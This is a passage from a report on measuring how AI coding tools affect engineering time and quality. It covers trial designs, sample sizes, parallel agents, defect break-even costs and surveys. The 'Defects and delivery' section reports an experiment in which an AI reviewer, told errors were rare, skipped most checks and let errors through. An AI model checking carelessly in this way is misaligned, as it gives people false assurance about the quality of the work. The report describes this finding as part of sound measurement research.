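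|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 50% less | 30% less | 20 points | 1 | 1 |
| Add a form field | 40% less | 25% less | 15 points | 2 | 2 |
| Fix a small bug | 30% less | 5% less | 25 points | 3 | 4 |
| Update a library | 20% less | 10% less | 10 points | 4 | 3 |
| Change billing rules | 10% less | 15% more | 25 points | 5 | 5 |

The average error is (20 + 15 + 25 + 10 + 25) / 5 = 19 percentage points. The engineers forecast an average saving of 30% and got 11%. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, is also 19 points, because every forecast was too optimistic. If some had been too pessimistic, the errors would have partly cancelled out in the first average, so the company should calculate both.

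To check the ranking, the company can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *d* as the difference between a task's two ranks and *n* as the number of tasks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

The engineers were good at predicting which tasks the tool would help most, but not how much it would help. The company could use their forecasts to decide where to introduce the tool first, but not to set deadlines. With only five tasks, however, random guessing would produce a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in 24.

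These averages count every kind of task equally, so the company should also weight the results by how long the team spends on each kind without the tool. If the team spends half its time on billing rules and divides the rest evenly among the other four kinds of task, the tool saves about 1% of its total time, compared with a forecast of 22.5%.

If tasks rarely repeat, the company can group them by forecast saving and compare the groups' measured savings, as both Becker and colleagues and TFD did with METR's data. It should choose the groups before seeing the results, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can make a chance difference look real.

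### Choosing a comparison

| Design | Main cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides for each task | Engineers do about half of the listed tasks without the tool | They may not list the tasks where they expect it to help most |
| Chance decides for each person | Some people go without the tool throughout, and the trial needs more people | Enthusiasts may refuse to take part, and both groups review each other's code |
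| Chance decides for each team | The trial needs many teams | With few teams, one unusual project can distort the result |
| Staggered rollout in random order | Later groups wait weeks or months | The comparison covers only the early effects, since everyone eventually gets the tool |
| Fixed tasks | The company pays several people to do the same work | The tasks may not resemble ordinary work |
| Time diary | Each person spends a few minutes a day on it | Entries depend on memory, and people choose when to use AI |

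Randomising which tasks engineers do with the tool is the most efficient way to measure its effect on completion time, because each engineer works both with and without it. But this can miss work the tool creates for others, such as extra review. To test whether customers get features sooner, the organisation has to compare whole teams.

A staggered rollout is often the easiest way to do that, since many companies introduce tools gradually anyway. The order has to be random, because the selection effect returns if managers give the tool to their keenest teams first. The company should also keep to the timetable, which Microsoft couldn't do in its Copilot experiment.

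A shorter, more intensive trial, which METR is considering, may make it easier to find participants. But a two-week trial would be too short to show whether the code is hard to maintain or whether people get better at using the tool.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a company wants to detect a 20% cut in time. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the cut if it is real. For two equal groups of independent tasks, the usual formula is:

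tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / (ln r)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The time with the tool divided by the time without it is *r*, here 0.8. The standard deviation of the logarithm of task time is *s*, which this example also assumes to be 0.8:

2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0498 ≈ 202

The company needs about 200 tasks in each group, or 400 in total. A deviation of 0.8 means that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. The 0.8 is an assumption, and the company should replace it with a figure from its own past tasks.

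Forecasts can reduce the number of tasks needed, because they account in advance for some of the differences in how long tasks take. In METR's first trial, Lijo found remaining deviations of 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without it after adjusting for the developers' forecasts. The next table compares the original assumption with a value between 0.60 and 0.66.

| Cut in time to detect | Tasks per group if s = 0.8 | Tasks per group if s = 0.63 |
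|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 900 | about 560 |
| 20% | about 200 | about 125 |
| 30% | about 80 | about 50 |
| 50% | about 20 | about 13 |

Ten engineers who each finish four suitable tasks a week would need ten weeks to complete 400 tasks. To detect a 10% cut in task time without using forecasts, they would need about 45 weeks, by which time the tool would probably be out of date. A small company can therefore test whether AI halves task time, but probably not whether it saves 10%.

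The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but one engineer's tasks tend to resemble each other. If chance assigns whole people to the tool, the company has to multiply the number of tasks by:

1 + (tasks per person − 1) × similarity

Similarity ranges from 0, if one person's tasks are no more alike than tasks by different people, to 1, if all of one person's tasks take the same time. With 20 tasks per person and an assumed similarity of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs about 590 tasks from 30 people.

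Even when tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without the tool, it may help some people more than others. Lijo simulated trials with 16 workers and 15 tasks each. The 95% confidence intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Intervals based on how much the estimate varied when each worker was left out in turn contained it 95% of the time.

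### When several agents run at once

Suppose an engineer starts an agent on one task at 9:00 and another on a second task at 9:15. She finishes the first at 10:30 and the second at 10:45. Each task took 90 minutes from start to finish, which adds up to 180 minutes, but she worked for only 105. She can't easily say how many of those 105 minutes she spent on each task.

Some engineers already routinely supervise several AI coding sessions at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 people with experience of doing this, ten of whom had done it more than 30 times. The researchers selected people for this experience, so the interviews don't show how common it is.

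One solution is to record an engineer's total working time on a batch of tasks. For example, the company lists six tasks and randomly decides whether she may use the new tool for the whole batch. If she may, she can run as many agents as she likes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) similarly suggests letting participants in future trials work on several issues at once, or giving them larger issues. The drawback is that using batches leaves fewer units to compare.

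A company could use the agents' records to estimate how long engineers work with them, by counting the ten-minute windows in which an engineer typed a message, as METR did. A short diary could cover time spent reading or testing code. The company should also record how many agents each engineer runs, to see whether those who run more finish more of the listed work.

An organisation can have a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which is cheaper than running a trial. In METR's analysis, the model's estimates correlated with human estimates at 0.83 (on a logarithmic scale), but the human estimates were guesses too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that used language models in a similar way, also treats its figures as only an upper bound on the time saved. Such estimates are therefore a poor substitute for a comparison group.

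### Defects and delivery

A company that records only time may count careless checking as a gain. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs written by another AI, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. Given the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was only 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. Because the reviewer was an AI, this is only weak evidence about engineers, but it shows how misplaced trust can save time and lower quality.

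Lijo recommends that someone check the finished work from both groups without knowing which group used AI. The company can then calculate how costly a defect would have to be to cancel out the time saved:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task

If the team with 200 changes a month really saves 18 minutes on each but lets through three more defects per 100 changes, it breaks even when an average defect takes 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. The tool is worth using if the average is less than those ten hours.

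Houck and colleagues describe EngThrive, the system Microsoft uses to measure the working conditions and output of tens of thousands of developers across the organisation.

| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Speed | Calendar time from first plans to customers |
| Ease | Share of time left for new work after meetings, incidents and other overhead |
| Quality | Pull requests completed per incident, and time needed to contain an incident |
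| Thriving | Developers' satisfaction, and the number of "bad days" with a lot of friction |

Microsoft treats thriving as a safeguard, and Houck and colleagues conclude that something is wrong with a change if the other measures improve but developers are worse off. They advise other companies to start with one or two measures per area, using surveys and basic records where they lack better data. Microsoft shows results only for groups of at least five people and never uses them to judge individuals, which should also make engineers more willing to give honest forecasts.

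Pull requests per incident can mislead when AI increases the number of pull requests. A team with 200 pull requests and 10 incidents scores 20. If agents raise these to 300 pull requests and 12 incidents, the score improves to 25, although customers suffer more incidents. A company testing AI should also report the number of incidents. A company using EngThrive still needs a comparison group, since any of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

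An organisation should decide in advance how long to measure. In 2020, one organisation gave all its developers two unplanned days off. They completed fewer pull requests on those days but caught up within 14 days, and their relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks. A one-week test would have made the days off look like a loss.

### Asking managers, and asking again

A company that can't run a trial, or wants to measure benefits too broad for one, can ask managers about the value of people's work, as METR advises AI companies to do. METR also recommends defining value carefully and getting enough responses. It would shorten its own questionnaire because many participants complained of survey fatigue.

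Value is harder to estimate than speed, and managers have their own biases. A manager who argued for buying the tool may want it to succeed, and one who sees only finished features may not know which ones involved AI. A company can reduce these problems by asking managers to rate work without telling them who used the tool.

A company that repeats its survey should ask the same people each time, as METR hopes to do. If a new group answered each year, the average might fall only because the new respondents were less enthusiastic. The company should also track who drops out, since engineers who have lost interest in AI may stop answering.
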